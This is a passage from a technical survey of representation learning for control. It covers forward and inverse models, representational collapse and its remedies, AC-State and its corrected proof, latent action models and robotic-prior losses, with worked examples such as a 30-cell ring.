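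Setting $W = I + v r^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $v$ and $r$ are vectors, reduces the number of parameters. For an eight-number state, the network outputs 16 numbers for $W$ instead of 64. This change did not reduce performance on any of the tasks tested, and it makes $W$ easier to read. Since $W s = s + v (r \cdot s)$, $r$ gives the combination of the state's numbers that drives the drift, and $v$ gives the drift's direction.

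They tested the method on four simulated tasks:

- moving an agent past six round obstacles on a plane, from images of 40 by 40 pixels
- swinging up and balancing a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly
- balancing a pole on a cart
- moving a robot arm with three links, from images of 128 by 128 pixels.

The training data were random transitions, from 3,000 for the plane to 30,000 for the arm. In the last three tasks, the encoder received two images at a time so it could infer velocity. To choose actions, the system encoded the current image and an image of the goal, then searched for actions that would bring the predicted states close to the encoded goal.

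On the plane, controllers using autoencoders trained without a transition model never reached the goal, even when a separate network learned the dynamics afterwards. Embed to Control always reached it, as did a version with one set of matrices for the whole plane. The pendulum task, tested from 30 starting positions, was harder.

| Model, pendulum task | Loss on the current image | Loss on the next image | Success |
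|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, dynamics learned afterwards | 7.5 | 8,791.2 | 0% |
| One set of matrices for all states | 115.5 | 125.3 | 0% |
| Embed to Control without the term for agreement between states | 64.4 | 87.7 | 0% |
| Nonlinear transition model | 59.6 | 72.6 | 63% |
| Embed to Control | 84.0 | 89.3 | 90% |

The variational autoencoder reconstructed the current image best but could not predict the next one. The third and last rows show that the model predicted the next image about equally well with and without the agreement term, but balanced the pendulum only with it. Predicting the next image well therefore doesn't establish that the learned state is fit for planning. The single set of matrices failed because gravity pulls on the pendulum differently at each angle, so anyone interpreting the model would need to compare its matrices at many angles.

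Watter and colleagues mapped the learned states by encoding an image for every valid position of the agent on the plane. Embed to Control arranged the states almost like the plane, while the autoencoders did not preserve its layout. For the pendulum, Embed to Control's map separated angle from velocity, and no other model they tested recovered the shape of the state space.

The model's costs were 53% higher for the cart (11.13 against 7.28) and 40% higher for the arm (85.12 against 60.74) than those of a planner with the simulator's true dynamics. Watter and colleagues describe these costs as only slightly worse, which understates the gap.

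### An encoder that outputs a constant

Embed to Control has a decoder, so it can't ignore the image entirely. Without one, the forward loss has a useless solution in which the encoder outputs the same vector $c$ for every image and the transition model predicts perfectly by always outputting $c$. This is called complete collapse. In a collapsed linear model, the action matrix $U$ is zero, so someone reading the matrices might wrongly conclude that the robot's actions have no effect.

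Training can gradually shrink the learned states towards a single point, because halving every state and adjusting the transition model to match cuts the squared error to a quarter. Dimensional collapse is a related failure in which the states still vary, but only in a few directions, because several dimensions repeat the same information. An encoder that stores the target but drops the robot is harder to notice, since its states vary a great deal between runs.

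One remedy is to train the state to predict something outside itself, such as the observation, through a decoder, or the reward. However, reconstructing observations biases the state toward large objects again. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) reports that reconstruction can help prevent collapse when rewards are rare, but that with distractors, training can diverge so badly that the agent learns nothing.

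Predicting only the next image is sometimes safer than reconstructing the current one. In the arena, knowing the screen's present colour doesn't help to predict its next colour, so storing it no longer reduces the error, while storing the target still does. If the screen showed a predictable animation, storing its current state would reduce the error again. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines next-image prediction with prediction of the next learned state. It puts a small adapter network before the state-prediction objective so that the forward loss does not act directly on the representation the agent uses.

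### Stopping the gradient

The most widely used remedy keeps the same loss but changes how training follows it. It treats the encoded next image as a fixed target, so that training can improve the prediction but cannot move the target closer to it. Researchers call this a stopped gradient. In many systems a second copy of the encoder, the target network, computes the target and follows the main encoder slowly:

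$$\bar\phi \leftarrow \tau \bar\phi + (1 - \tau)\phi$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the main encoder at each update. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) used such a copy to train game-playing agents. The constant encoder still has zero loss under this scheme, and for some years it was unclear why training didn't converge to it.

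*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo et al., 2022) answers this question for a simple case. The environment has a finite number of states, and the encoder is a table $\Phi$ with one row of $k$ numbers for each state. If the one-hot vectors $x$ and $y$ represent the current and next states, the learned states are $\Phi^\top x$ and $\Phi^\top y$. The agent follows a fixed policy, and a matrix $M$ predicts the next learned state from the current one, without the action as input. The prediction error is $e = M^\top \Phi^\top x - \Phi^\top y$.

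They assume that the predictor learns much faster than the encoder, so that $M$ is always the best predictor for the current table. The errors of a best linear predictor are uncorrelated with its inputs, which means $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^\top x\, e^\top] = 0$. With the target held fixed, gradient descent changes the encoder at the rate $\dot\Phi = -2\,\mathbb{E}[x e^\top] M^\top$. Multiplying by $\Phi^\top$ gives

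$$\Phi^\top \dot\Phi = -2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi^\top x\, e^\top]\, M^\top = 0$$

so $\Phi^\top \Phi$ never changes. This matrix contains the lengths of the table's columns and the angles between them. Columns that start out different can't become identical, and no column can shrink to zero. Intuitively, a fast predictor has already made any gain that rescaling the encoder could offer.

Tang and colleagues ran simulations on 100 randomly generated environments. The columns stayed nearly perpendicular when the predictor was optimal and the gradient was stopped, but began to align when they removed either condition.

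The theory also describes what the encoder learns. A feature, which assigns a number to every state, is an eigenvector of the transition matrix if its expected value after one step is always the same multiple $\lambda$ of its current value. Such a feature persists when $\lambda$ is near 1 and can't be predicted when $\lambda$ is near 0. Under further assumptions, training tends to increase a score that is highest when the learned state spans the $k$ most predictable features, those with the largest $\lambda^2$.

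Predictable features are not always meaningful to a person. Because the score squares $\lambda$, a feature that changes sign at every step scores as high as one that stays the same. For example, if a robot always moves one tile on a floor patterned like a chessboard, the colour under it alternates at every step, so $\lambda = -1$ and one dimension of the learned state may encode the colour. Another dimension may hold only a constant, since a feature with the same value everywhere has $\lambda = 1$.

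The theory also makes the restrictive assumptions that the agent visits all states equally often and that moving from A to B is as likely as moving from B to A. The second assumption is false for a robot that heads for a target. Training can also stall before it reaches the best features. Tang and colleagues built a three-state environment in which a single encoder hardly improved, and proposed a second encoder that predicts backwards in time to deal with such cases. With ordinary step sizes, they saw partial collapse even when the idealised theory ruled it out.

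### Adding actions to the theory

A predictor that doesn't receive the action averages over everything the agent might do. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this loses. Their analysis adds assumptions, including that the agent chooses all actions equally often and that the same features are eigenvectors for every action. Each feature then has one $\lambda$ per action, and the objectives rank features by different quantities:

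$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a^2]}_{\text{predictor receives the action}} = \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a]\right)^2}_{\text{predictor does not}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_a(\lambda_a)}_{\text{difference between actions}}$$

A lamp with two actions, one that toggles it and one that leaves it alone, shows how including the action changes what the encoder learns. For the feature "on or off", toggling gives $\lambda = -1$ and leaving it alone gives $\lambda = 1$. These values average to 0, so a predictor without the action can't predict the lamp's next state better than chance, and training gives the encoder no incentive to store the feature. The squares average to 1, so an encoder trained with the action keeps it. The target in the arena has $\lambda = 1$ under every action, so both averages are 1.

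Khetarpal and colleagues also tested an objective based on the variance alone, which would keep the lamp and drop the target. This objective came closest to representing what the agent can affect, but it was a poor basis for reinforcement learning because it discards features that help predict future reward. The version that received the action performed best overall on small grid worlds and classic control problems.

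Ni and colleagues extended the proof against collapse to actions, partial observability and slowly updated targets, still with linear models. They then tested neural networks on simulated robot tasks. They encoded 512 observations as learned states of 50 numbers each and computed the rank, the number of independent directions in which the states vary. All encoders started at the full rank of 50. When the gradient could flow into the target, the rank fell sharply and the agents collected less reward. Stopping the gradient prevented most of this decline.

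On 20 grid-world tasks, the representation kept its rank only with the slowly updated copy. Stopping the gradient without a slow copy let the rank fall during training, although less than when the gradient was not stopped. The theory does not distinguish between stopping the gradient with and without a slow copy. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their proof may not hold beyond linear models and that none of their experiments used camera images.

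They also added up to 256 dimensions of random noise to the robot tasks. Agents that predicted the next observation deteriorated much faster than agents that predicted the next learned state, which fits the example of the flickering screen. On the grid worlds, which had clean observations and few rewards, predicting observations worked better. The effect of a forward loss also varied in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), which added one to another algorithm and found it essential in some environments and harmful in others.

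According to *VJEPA* (2026), collapse to a constant encoder cannot be the best solution of its objective, which predicts a distribution over the next learned state, as long as the target encoder gives different outputs for at least some inputs. The theorem does not guarantee that this condition will hold during training. If the target encoder is a slow copy of the main one, the outputs of both could still shrink together until they are constant, so something else has to keep the targets diverse.

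### Penalties on the spread of states

Another approach adds a penalty when the learned states in a training batch are too similar. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) takes two terms from a method called VICReg. For a batch of learned states with $d$ dimensions, the variance term has the form

$$v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\left(0,\; \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_j) + \epsilon}\right)$$

which is positive whenever a dimension's standard deviation falls below the threshold $\gamma$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the calculation stable. The covariance term penalizes dimensions that rise and fall together, which discourages dimensional collapse.

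The variance term prevents collapse only if its weight is large enough. With $\gamma = 1$ and a weight of 0.5, a constant encoder incurs a penalty of about 0.5. If the environment is so hard to predict that the best informative encoder has a total loss of 0.8, the constant encoder still has the lower loss. *Vision-Predictor-Action* derives this condition in general form and cautions that a state that has not collapsed may still miss differences that matter to the task.

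In an extreme case, an encoder in the arena could satisfy both penalties and have zero forward error without representing the robot at all. Suppose a batch mixes images from many runs, and the encoder outputs four numbers: the target's two coordinates, measured from the centre of the floor, and the square of each coordinate minus the average of that square. If the targets are spread evenly over the floor, these numbers are uncorrelated, and after scaling they satisfy both penalties. The forward error is zero because the target doesn't move during a run.

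*AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that current methods mostly check overall statistics of the learned states and can miss a selective loss of information about cause and effect. Some recent systems go further than VICReg and push the states towards a Gaussian distribution. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) objects that this imposes the same shape on every environment, and instead requires that the action taken be recoverable from the learned states.

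Contrastive terms work by comparison. The predicted state has to be closer to the true next state than to the encodings of other images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s^{(j)} \rVert^2\right)}$$

The sum runs over $N$ candidates, including the true one. A constant encoder makes them all equally distant, so its loss is $\log N$, or about 5.5 for 256 candidates, the same as guessing. The choice of candidates determines what the encoder has to store. The target's position is often enough to pick out the right image when the other candidates come from different runs. If they come from the same run, the target is identical in every image, so the encoder needs the robot's position.

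### Checking for collapse

A low forward loss doesn't show that training has worked, because collapse also produces a low loss. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) compares world models using two other measurements. The first is a linear probe's $R^2$ on held-out data. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The second is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the learned states spread across.

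The two measurements detected different failures. One comparison model, built on a recurrent network called a GRU, failed mainly because its states had low rank. Another, a plain feedforward network, had states of reasonable rank, but the probe could recover almost nothing from them, so checking rank alone would have missed the problem. The study also included six variants of its own method, each trained from three random starts, to test whether the method's stability depended on one safeguard against collapse.

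A probe score near zero shows only that the chosen variable can't be read linearly from the state, so *UWM-JEPA* goes too far in treating it as direct evidence of collapse. In the arena, the four-number encoder that stores only the target would score near zero for the robot and near 1 for the target. An experimenter who saw only the robot's score would need other probes to find out what the state contains.

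### World models and imagined futures

A world model combines an encoder with a transition model that an agent can use to try out actions without performing them. Dreamer agents learn their policy largely from these imagined sequences. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) explains that accurate reward prediction should in principle be enough to train the agent, but that Dreamer also reconstructs images because they provide a richer training signal. Distractors make this signal noisy, so the study replaces the full image with one showing only the task-relevant parts, which a designer has to specify.

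Dreamer has a decoder, so a person can view its predictions as images. An experimenter encodes a real image, applies the transition model repeatedly with a chosen series of actions, and decodes each predicted state. Watter and colleagues produced such a sequence for the pole on the cart, in which only the first image was real. These decoded rollouts can reveal a lot about the transition model, especially when the agent would not normally take the chosen actions. If an experimenter steers the imagined robot into a wall and it passes through, the model has not learned that walls block movement.

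Many recent world models have no decoder. TD-MPC2, which plans actions for simulated robots, and V-JEPA 2, which learns from video, predict learned states directly. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists V-JEPA among many methods that rely on a stopped gradient. To get pictures from such a model, researchers have to train a decoder afterwards, with the encoder frozen. These pictures need the same caution as an autoencoder's reconstructions, because the decoder can draw the unchanging parts of a scene from its own weights.

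### What a rollout says about the agent's decision

How closely a rollout relates to a decision depends on how the agent uses its transition model. Embed to Control chooses its actions by predicting a future, so decoding the chosen plan shows the future that the planner compared with the goal. Dreamer's policy learns from imagined futures, but it acts by mapping the learned state directly to an action. In the 2020 game-playing agents, the forward loss only trained the encoder, so a rollout from such a model shows a future that played no part in choosing the action.

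Even when an agent plans with a forward model, decoded images show only indirectly what the planner uses. Embed to Control measures the distance to the goal between learned states, not between images. If one dimension of the state follows the lighting, as some of Finn and colleagues' feature points did, a slight change in brightness could greatly increase a plan's measured distance to the goal while the decoded images looked almost the same to a person. The decoder may also accurately reproduce details of the screen that the policy ignores.

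To test whether the policy uses what the rollout shows, an experimenter can change the numbers in the state that the decoder uses to draw the target, so that the target appears on the other side of the arena, and then give the altered state to the policy. If the robot still heads for the old spot, the policy is not using those numbers, even though the decoder is.

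## What does an inverse model reveal about what the agent controls?

An inverse model predicts which action the agent took from the learned states before and after a step. Training the encoder on this task encourages it to store what the agent's actions change rather than distractions such as a flickering screen. Researchers have relied on this effect since at least 2016. The learned state can still be an incomplete record of what the agent controls, because the model can recover every action from a state that omits most of the agent's position. The state can also omit things that the agent doesn't control but needs to know about.

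### Predicting the action

The training data are the same as for a forward model. From the learned states of two consecutive arena images, a second network $g$ assigns a probability to each of the four actions. The loss is small when the true action gets a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = -\log p_g\left(a_t \mid \phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+1})\right)$$

If the robot chooses uniformly at random among its four actions and the encoder is constant, $g$ can do no better than assign each action a probability of 1/4, which gives a loss of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Collapse to a constant encoder, which is a risk with forward models, therefore raises this loss. An encoder that stores the robot's two coordinates reduces the loss to zero on the open floor, where each action moves the robot in a different direction. In the north-west corner, the north and west actions both leave the robot in place,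 so $g$ cannot distinguish these two actions with any encoder.

The robot's actions affect neither the screen nor the target, so neither helps $g$ reduce this loss, even though the reward depends on the target.

Although the screen doesn't help $g$ predict the action, the loss doesn't penalize an encoder for storing it, so traces of it can remain unless the designer also limits how much the state can hold. The encoder's state also depends on how the data were collected. If the robot was already heading for the target when it collected the images, the target's position would help $g$ predict which way the robot tried to go in the corner, so the loss would favor an encoder that keeps that position.

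An encoder trained with this loss can also omit things that the robot controls. Suppose the robot can push a box. The robot's own movement is enough to identify the action, so the encoder can leave out the box's position.

### The poking robot

In *Learning to Poke by Poking* (2016), Agrawal, Nair and colleagues avoided this problem by having a Baxter robot take just one picture before and one after each poke of an object on a table. Neither picture shows the path of the finger, so the main evidence for the poke is how the object moved. The robot made over 100,000 pokes on 16 objects in more than 400 hours.

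The inverse model predicted the poke's location on a 20-by-20 grid, its angle in 36 bins and its length in 11, one of which meant no poke at all. A forward model trained on the same features at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}$$

Agrawal and colleagues saw the two losses as complementary. With the forward loss alone, all the features could shrink to zero. The inverse loss prevents this because the poke has to be predicted from the features. The forward loss discourages features that help predict the poke but don't change predictably.

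In tests, the robot was shown a picture of a goal and could make up to ten pokes, choosing each one from the current picture and the goal picture. It moved familiar objects and a cup of unfamiliar shape over distances much longer than any single poke in training. It failed when another object stood in the way, because it planned only one poke at a time and pushed the obstacle along too. When the goal was far away, the joint model did better than an inverse model alone. In a simulation, this advantage appeared with 10,000 or 20,000 training examples but disappeared with 100,000, which suggests that the forward loss mainly compensates for limited data.

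Agrawal and colleagues also tried to find out what the features contained. They compared the robot with a simple program that located each object and poked it towards the goal, ignoring its shape. Both learned models turned objects to the right angle more accurately than this program, so their features must have contained something about shape as well as location. The evidence for location was weaker. Images with similar features tended to show objects in similar places, but the researchers say they can't prove that the model learned to detect location.

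### Curiosity without the screen

A year later, researchers from the same laboratory used an inverse model to decide what a game-playing agent should explore. When an agent rarely receives a reward, researchers can give it a substitute reward for reaching situations it predicts badly. But if the agent predicts pixels, it may stop in front of a screen of random noise, because it will never learn to predict the noise.

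Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore measured the prediction error on features from an inverse model. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module turns each observation into 288 numbers, trains them to reveal the action, and trains a forward model to predict the next 288 numbers. The substitute reward is proportional to the forward model's squared error:

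$$r^{\text{curiosity}}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

If the features leave out the noisy screen, the screen can't contribute to the error, and the agent gains nothing by watching it.

They tested the module in a nine-room maze built on the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest up to about 350 steps away, and in Super Mario Bros with no game reward. In the maze, the curiosity reward was crucial when game rewards were rare. In Mario, an agent trained on curiosity alone crossed a significant part of the first level, then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch. Later methods have overtaken these results. *BYOL-Explore* (2022), which rewards the agent for errors in predicting a slowly updated copy of its own learned state, reports better exploration on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore.

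The paper's account of what the features should contain has proved more lasting, although the method doesn't fully achieve it. Pathak and colleagues distinguish things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle driven by someone else), and things it doesn't control that don't affect it (such as leaves in the wind). They write that good features should cover the first two kinds but not the third. But they also explain that the inverse loss gives no incentive to encode anything the agent's actions don't influence, which includes the other vehicle as well as the leaves.

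### A ring of 30 cells

Even for things the agent does control, recovering the action can take very little information. Imagine a robot on a circular track of 30 cells, numbered 0 to 29, with three actions: left, right and stay. Now give the encoder only three possible outputs, the remainder when the cell number is divided by 3:

$$\phi(x) = x \bmod 3$$

A step to the right raises this code by 1 (with 2 going back to 0), a step to the left lowers it by 1, and staying leaves it unchanged. The inverse model can therefore recover every action. The same rule holds between cells 29 and 0 because 30 is a multiple of 3.

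Ten cells share each code. If the only reward is in cell 12, the robot's learned state there is the same as in cells 0, 3, 6 and six others, so a policy that takes only the code as input must treat all ten cells alike. A policy that moves right until the code is 0 and then stays there will stop at the reward from three of the 30 starting cells. Further training would not help this agent. Echchahed and Castro warn that a representation with too little information prevents an agent from converging to the best policy.

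Adding a forward model, as in the poking robot and the curiosity module, doesn't solve the problem. The current code and the action determine the next code exactly, so the forward loss is also zero. The state doesn't show the usual signs of collapse either, because its three values occur equally often. A probe trained to predict the cell would reveal the problem, because its accuracy could not exceed 10%.

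Storing the full cell number also gives zero one-step loss, and a large network may well do this. But limiting the state to make it compact or readable pushes the encoder towards three codes.

### Predicting the first of several actions

The remedy is to predict the first action from two observations several steps apart. Suppose the robot moves at random, starts in cell 10 and takes two steps. If it ends in cell 12, it must have gone right twice, so the first action was right. If it ends in cell 9, it must have gone left once and stayed once, so the first action was equally likely to be left or stay.

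Cells 9 and 12 both have code 0. An inverse model given only this code can't distinguish the three routes, each with a different first action, so its average loss is $\log 3$, about 1.10. If the encoder separates the two cells, the loss drops to about 0.46. It can't reach zero, because the first action is still uncertain when the robot ends in cell 9. The remaining loss doesn't matter for training, since separating the cells still improves the prediction.

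A longer horizon separates more cells. For each maximum number of steps, the table gives a code that predicts the first action as well as the full cell number does.

| Maximum steps between observations | Code that is still good enough | Cells that share a code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position modulo 3 | 10 |
| 2 | Position modulo 5 | 6 |
| 7 | Position modulo 15 | 2 |
| 8 or more | The position itself | 1 |

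With seven steps, the encoder can still confuse cells on opposite sides of the ring, because the robot can't reach both from the same start in time. With eight steps, the robot can reach the cell 8 to the right or the cell 7 to the left, which are opposite each other.

### The guarantee behind AC-State

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, turned this idea into a method called AC-State. Its loss averages over the number of steps $k$ between the two observations, up to a maximum $K$:

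$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AC}} = \mathbb{E}_{k \sim \{1,\dots,K\}}\left[-\log p_g\left(a_t \mid \phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+k}), k\right)\right]$$

Many encoders can achieve the lowest possible loss, including one that copies the whole image. AC-State selects the one with the fewest distinct outputs. In practice, it approximates this by penalizing the information in the encoder's output and restricting that output to a limited set of discrete codes.

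The theorem says that, with unlimited data, this encoder recovers the "control-endogenous" state, meaning everything the agent can control or that affects its control, such as an obstacle in its way. It discards everything else. The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The part of the environment that the agent controls has finitely many states and responds to actions without any randomness.
- The rest of the environment changes independently of the agent and its actions, though it may follow complicated patterns of its own.
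- Each observation belongs to only one combination of the two parts.
- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other within $D$ steps, and $K$ is at least $D$.
- The policy that collects the data tries every action in every controllable state and ignores the rest of the environment.

Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that finiteness rules out continuous control, and that an arm with many joints would have too many states. The limit on $D$ excludes irreversible changes, such as a robot getting stuck or breaking. A robot that acts at random satisfies the last assumption, but one that heads for a target does not. We can also conclude little from the guarantee about inverse models that work with continuous positions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which trains a single-step inverse model with continuous states and actions, notes that its setting differs from AC-State's in every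 important respect.

The results are impressive where the assumptions roughly hold. Lamb and colleagues moved a real robot arm at random between nine positions for six hours, with a television, flashing lights and people in the background. They then trained a probe to identify the arm's position from each learned state.

| Method | Positions identified correctly | Image reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
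| Autoencoder | 20.8% | 50.6 |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% | 45.2 |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 88.7 |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 88.0 |

The one-step model merged three separate positions in the middle row, the same ones it could merge according to the theory. The reconstruction errors come from decoders that the team trained to visualize each state. AC-State's pictures showed the arm in the right place but left the television and lights blank, so they were much less accurate pixel by pixel than the autoencoder's.

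AC-State can also identify which of several identical figures the agent controls. In one test, nine copies of a maze each contained a moving figure, but only one figure responded to the agent's actions. Extra actions that sent the agent back to the start made random exploration very difficult. AC-State found all 68 positions in the agent's maze, while the three comparison methods found 20 to 25.

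The result is also fairly easy to read, since each code is a point on a map and each action is an arrow to another point. A person can count the points and follow a route. However, AC-State used 77 codes for the 68 positions by the end of one run, so some positions appeared on the map more than once.

### Where AC-State goes wrong

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found a mistake in the proof. The proof assumes that if the agent can get anywhere within $D$ steps, then for any two states there is a starting state from which it could reach either one in the same number of steps, at most $D$. That number, which they call the witness distance, can be much larger than $D$.

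Their smallest counterexample has four states, and the agent has a real choice in only one of them. One action starts a three-step loop, and the other a two-step loop. $K=3$ is too small even though the agent can reach any state within three steps. Two of the states become alternatives only after four steps, when the agent's position depends on which loop it took first, so with $K=3$ the encoder can merge them without losing accuracy.

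Levine and colleagues prove that $K = 2D^2 + D$ is always enough when the witness distances are finite, and they construct environments that need a $K$ of about $D^2/2$. For the ring of 30 cells, $D$ is 15 and the formula gives 465, although eight steps are enough. The ring is an easy case because the robot can stay put. The original claim holds whenever the agent can remain in at least one state, which is why they call the failures edge cases.

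Regular cycles cause a more serious problem. If the agent can return to a state only after, say, an even number of steps, some pairs of states have an infinite witness distance, and no value of $K$ is large enough. The proposed fix, ACDF, adds a forward model that has to predict the next code exactly. In an ordinary maze like the one above, AC-State and ACDF both learned a usable map in all 20 training runs. In a maze designed to have regular cycles, AC-State succeeded in 1 run of 20 and ACDF in 19.

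The ring shows that even a correct answer can be surprising. Take away the stay action, so that every step switches the robot between odd and even cells. The inverse model knows how many steps have passed, so it can work out the rest from the position modulo 15, and the encoder merges each cell with the one opposite. ACDF would do the same, because the next code is perfectly predictable. By the formal definition this isn't an error. The switch between odd and even happens whatever the robot does, so it counts as a clock outside its control. But cell 12 now looks the same as cell 27, and the robot still can't tell whether it has reached the reward. (The six-state cycle that Lamb and colleagues use to criticize one-step inverse models has no stay action either, so their own method would leave its merged states merged.)

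### What an agent needs besides what it controls

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked when a training objective guarantees a state that is good enough for reinforcement learning. They call an objective sufficient if every representation that maximizes it separates any two situations in which the same action leads to different expected rewards, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Two of the objectives they compared are

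$$J_{\text{fwd}} = I(s_{t+1};\, s_t, a_t), \qquad J_{\text{inv}} = I(a_t;\, s_{t+k} \mid s_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The forward objective is sufficient for every possible reward, and the inverse objective is not.

This doesn't contradict the finding that an ordinary forward loss allows the state to collapse. That loss only asks for predictable states, whereas $J_{\text{fwd}}$ also asks for varied ones:

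$$J_{\text{fwd}} = H(s_{t+1}) - H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first term measures how much the states vary, and the second measures how uncertain the next state remains after the prediction. On the ring, the second term is zero for both the three codes and the full position. The first term is $\log 3$, about 1.1, for the codes and $\log 30$, about 3.4, for the full position, so optimizing the forward objective selects the position. The drawback of this objective is that it retains all predictable information, including an animation unrelated to the task.

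Rakelly and colleagues prove that also requiring the state to predict the current reward isn't enough to repair the inverse objective. In the ring, if the reward is in cell 12, the encoder would have to give that cell its own code, but cells 10 and 13 could still share one because neither contains a reward. The robot then couldn't tell which of the two cells it is in, although it should go right from cell 10 and left from cell 13.

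Their experiments used a simple video game in which a paddle must catch falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 random steps, froze it, and then trained a policy on the learned state. With the inverse encoder, the policy learned more slowly and ended with less reward, and a decoder trained on the state located the fruit poorly. Adding coloured circles to the background made the difference larger. With the forward objective, the policy did at least as well as one trained directly on images in every version.

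Like the target in the arena, the fruit is something the agent doesn't control but has to react to. Rakelly and colleagues give the more worrying example of a car at a traffic light. The car doesn't affect the light's colour, so an inverse model may leave the colour out of its representation, and the policy may then drive through a red light.

### Inferring actions from video

All of these methods need a record of the agent's actions. Most video has none, so latent action models learn a substitute. One network looks at two consecutive frames and outputs a short code, the latent action. A second network receives the first frame and the code and predicts the second frame. The code has to be small, since otherwise it could contain the whole second frame. The designer hopes the code will represent what the person or robot in the video did.

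Without recorded actions, the code doesn't have to represent what the agent does, so the screen becomes a problem again. Suppose the code has four possible values, enough for the robot's four actions. As before, the screen has 256 pixels that flash between black and white, and the robot covers 36 pixels and moves by its own width at each step.

If the code stores the action, the model predicts the robot's movement perfectly but cannot predict the screen's colour, and the squared error is 64, as it was for the autoencoder that left the screen out. The code can instead store the screen's colour and whether the robot's action is "north or east" or "south or west". The model then predicts the screen correctly but has two equally likely places for the robot, which gives an error of 0.5 at each of 72 pixels, or a total squared error of 18. Training will therefore favour the second code, which uses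 half its capacity for the screen and only partly identifies the robot's action. A code with eight values could store both in full, but each value would still combine the robot's action with the screen's colour.

Two studies from 2025 also suggest that latent actions can capture changes the agent did not cause. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) connects a linear version of these models to principal component analysis, which keeps the largest variations whatever their cause. Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, found that an established method struggled when simulated robots appeared among distractors. Supplying the true actions for as little as 2.5% of the data during training substantially improved the policies built on the latent actions. Developers who want to interpret latent actions as the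 agent's own should therefore check them against some recorded actions.

### When something is missing from the state

If no method can recover a traffic light's colour from a self-driving car's learned state, and the policy has no other input, the policy can't respond to that colour. A developer who discovers this can catch the danger before the car has driven anywhere. One failed probe isn't enough to show that the colour is missing, because a linear probe can miss information that the policy, which is itself a neural network, could still use.

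The developer can't conclude that the light is irrelevant, because an inverse loss doesn't train the encoder to keep the light, even if much depends on it. A missing factor may also be something the agent controls. The robot on the ring fully controls its position, but a state with only three codes for the 30 cells can still predict every action. The state can also omit a box that the robot pushes, or anything the robot could have moved but never touched during data collection.

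A feature's presence in the state also doesn't show that the agent controls it. The state may contain the screen because nothing in the loss removed it, or because the policy that collected the data reacted to it. To find out what an agent controls, an experimenter has to start the environment from the same situation several times, vary only the actions, and see what ends up different.

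## How can knowledge about the world be written into a loss?

Training with an inverse model doesn't push the encoder to store the target, because the robot can't move it. A designer who knows that the target determines the reward can add a penalty to the loss for states that leave the target out. Of all the families of loss, these prior-knowledge losses make it easiest to see what the encoder is trained to do, because a person can read the assumption from the formula. However, training pushes the state to fit the assumption even if the assumption is false.

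### Four assumptions about a robot's world

*State Representation Learning in Robotics* (Jonschkowski and Brock, 2014) proposed the best-known set of these losses and called the assumptions behind them robotic priors. The versions below come from *Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge* (Jonschkowski, 2018). They use the change in the learned state over one step, $\Delta s_t = s_{t+1} - s_t$, and compare pairs of moments $t_1$ and $t_2$ from the training data.

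Slowness, also called temporal coherence, is the assumption that whatever matters to the task changes gradually:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{slow}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \Delta s_t \rVert^2\right]$$

A traffic light makes this assumption false, since it matters a great deal to a car and changes from one image to the next.

Proportionality is the assumption that the same action always changes the state by the same amount:

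$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prop}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\lVert \Delta s_{t_2} \rVert - \lVert \Delta s_{t_1} \rVert\right)^2 \,\middle|\, a_{t_1} = a_{t_2}\right]$$

Despite the name, the formula does not contain the size of the action, because the robot doesn't know that size beforehand. The assumption is false at a wall, where an action that would move the robot one step on open floor doesn't move it at all.

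Repeatability adds direction. The same action in similar situations should change the state in the same way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lVert s_{t_2} - s_{t_1} \rVert^2}\, \lVert \Delta s_{t_2} - \Delta s_{t_1} \rVert^2 \,\middle|\, a_{t_1} = a_{t_2}\right]$$

The exponential is 1 for identical states and approaches 0 for distant ones, so the loss mostly compares situations that the encoder already maps to nearby states. The loss assumes that the same action has similar effects in similar states, which may not hold if wheels sometimes slip or the outcome is random for any other reason.

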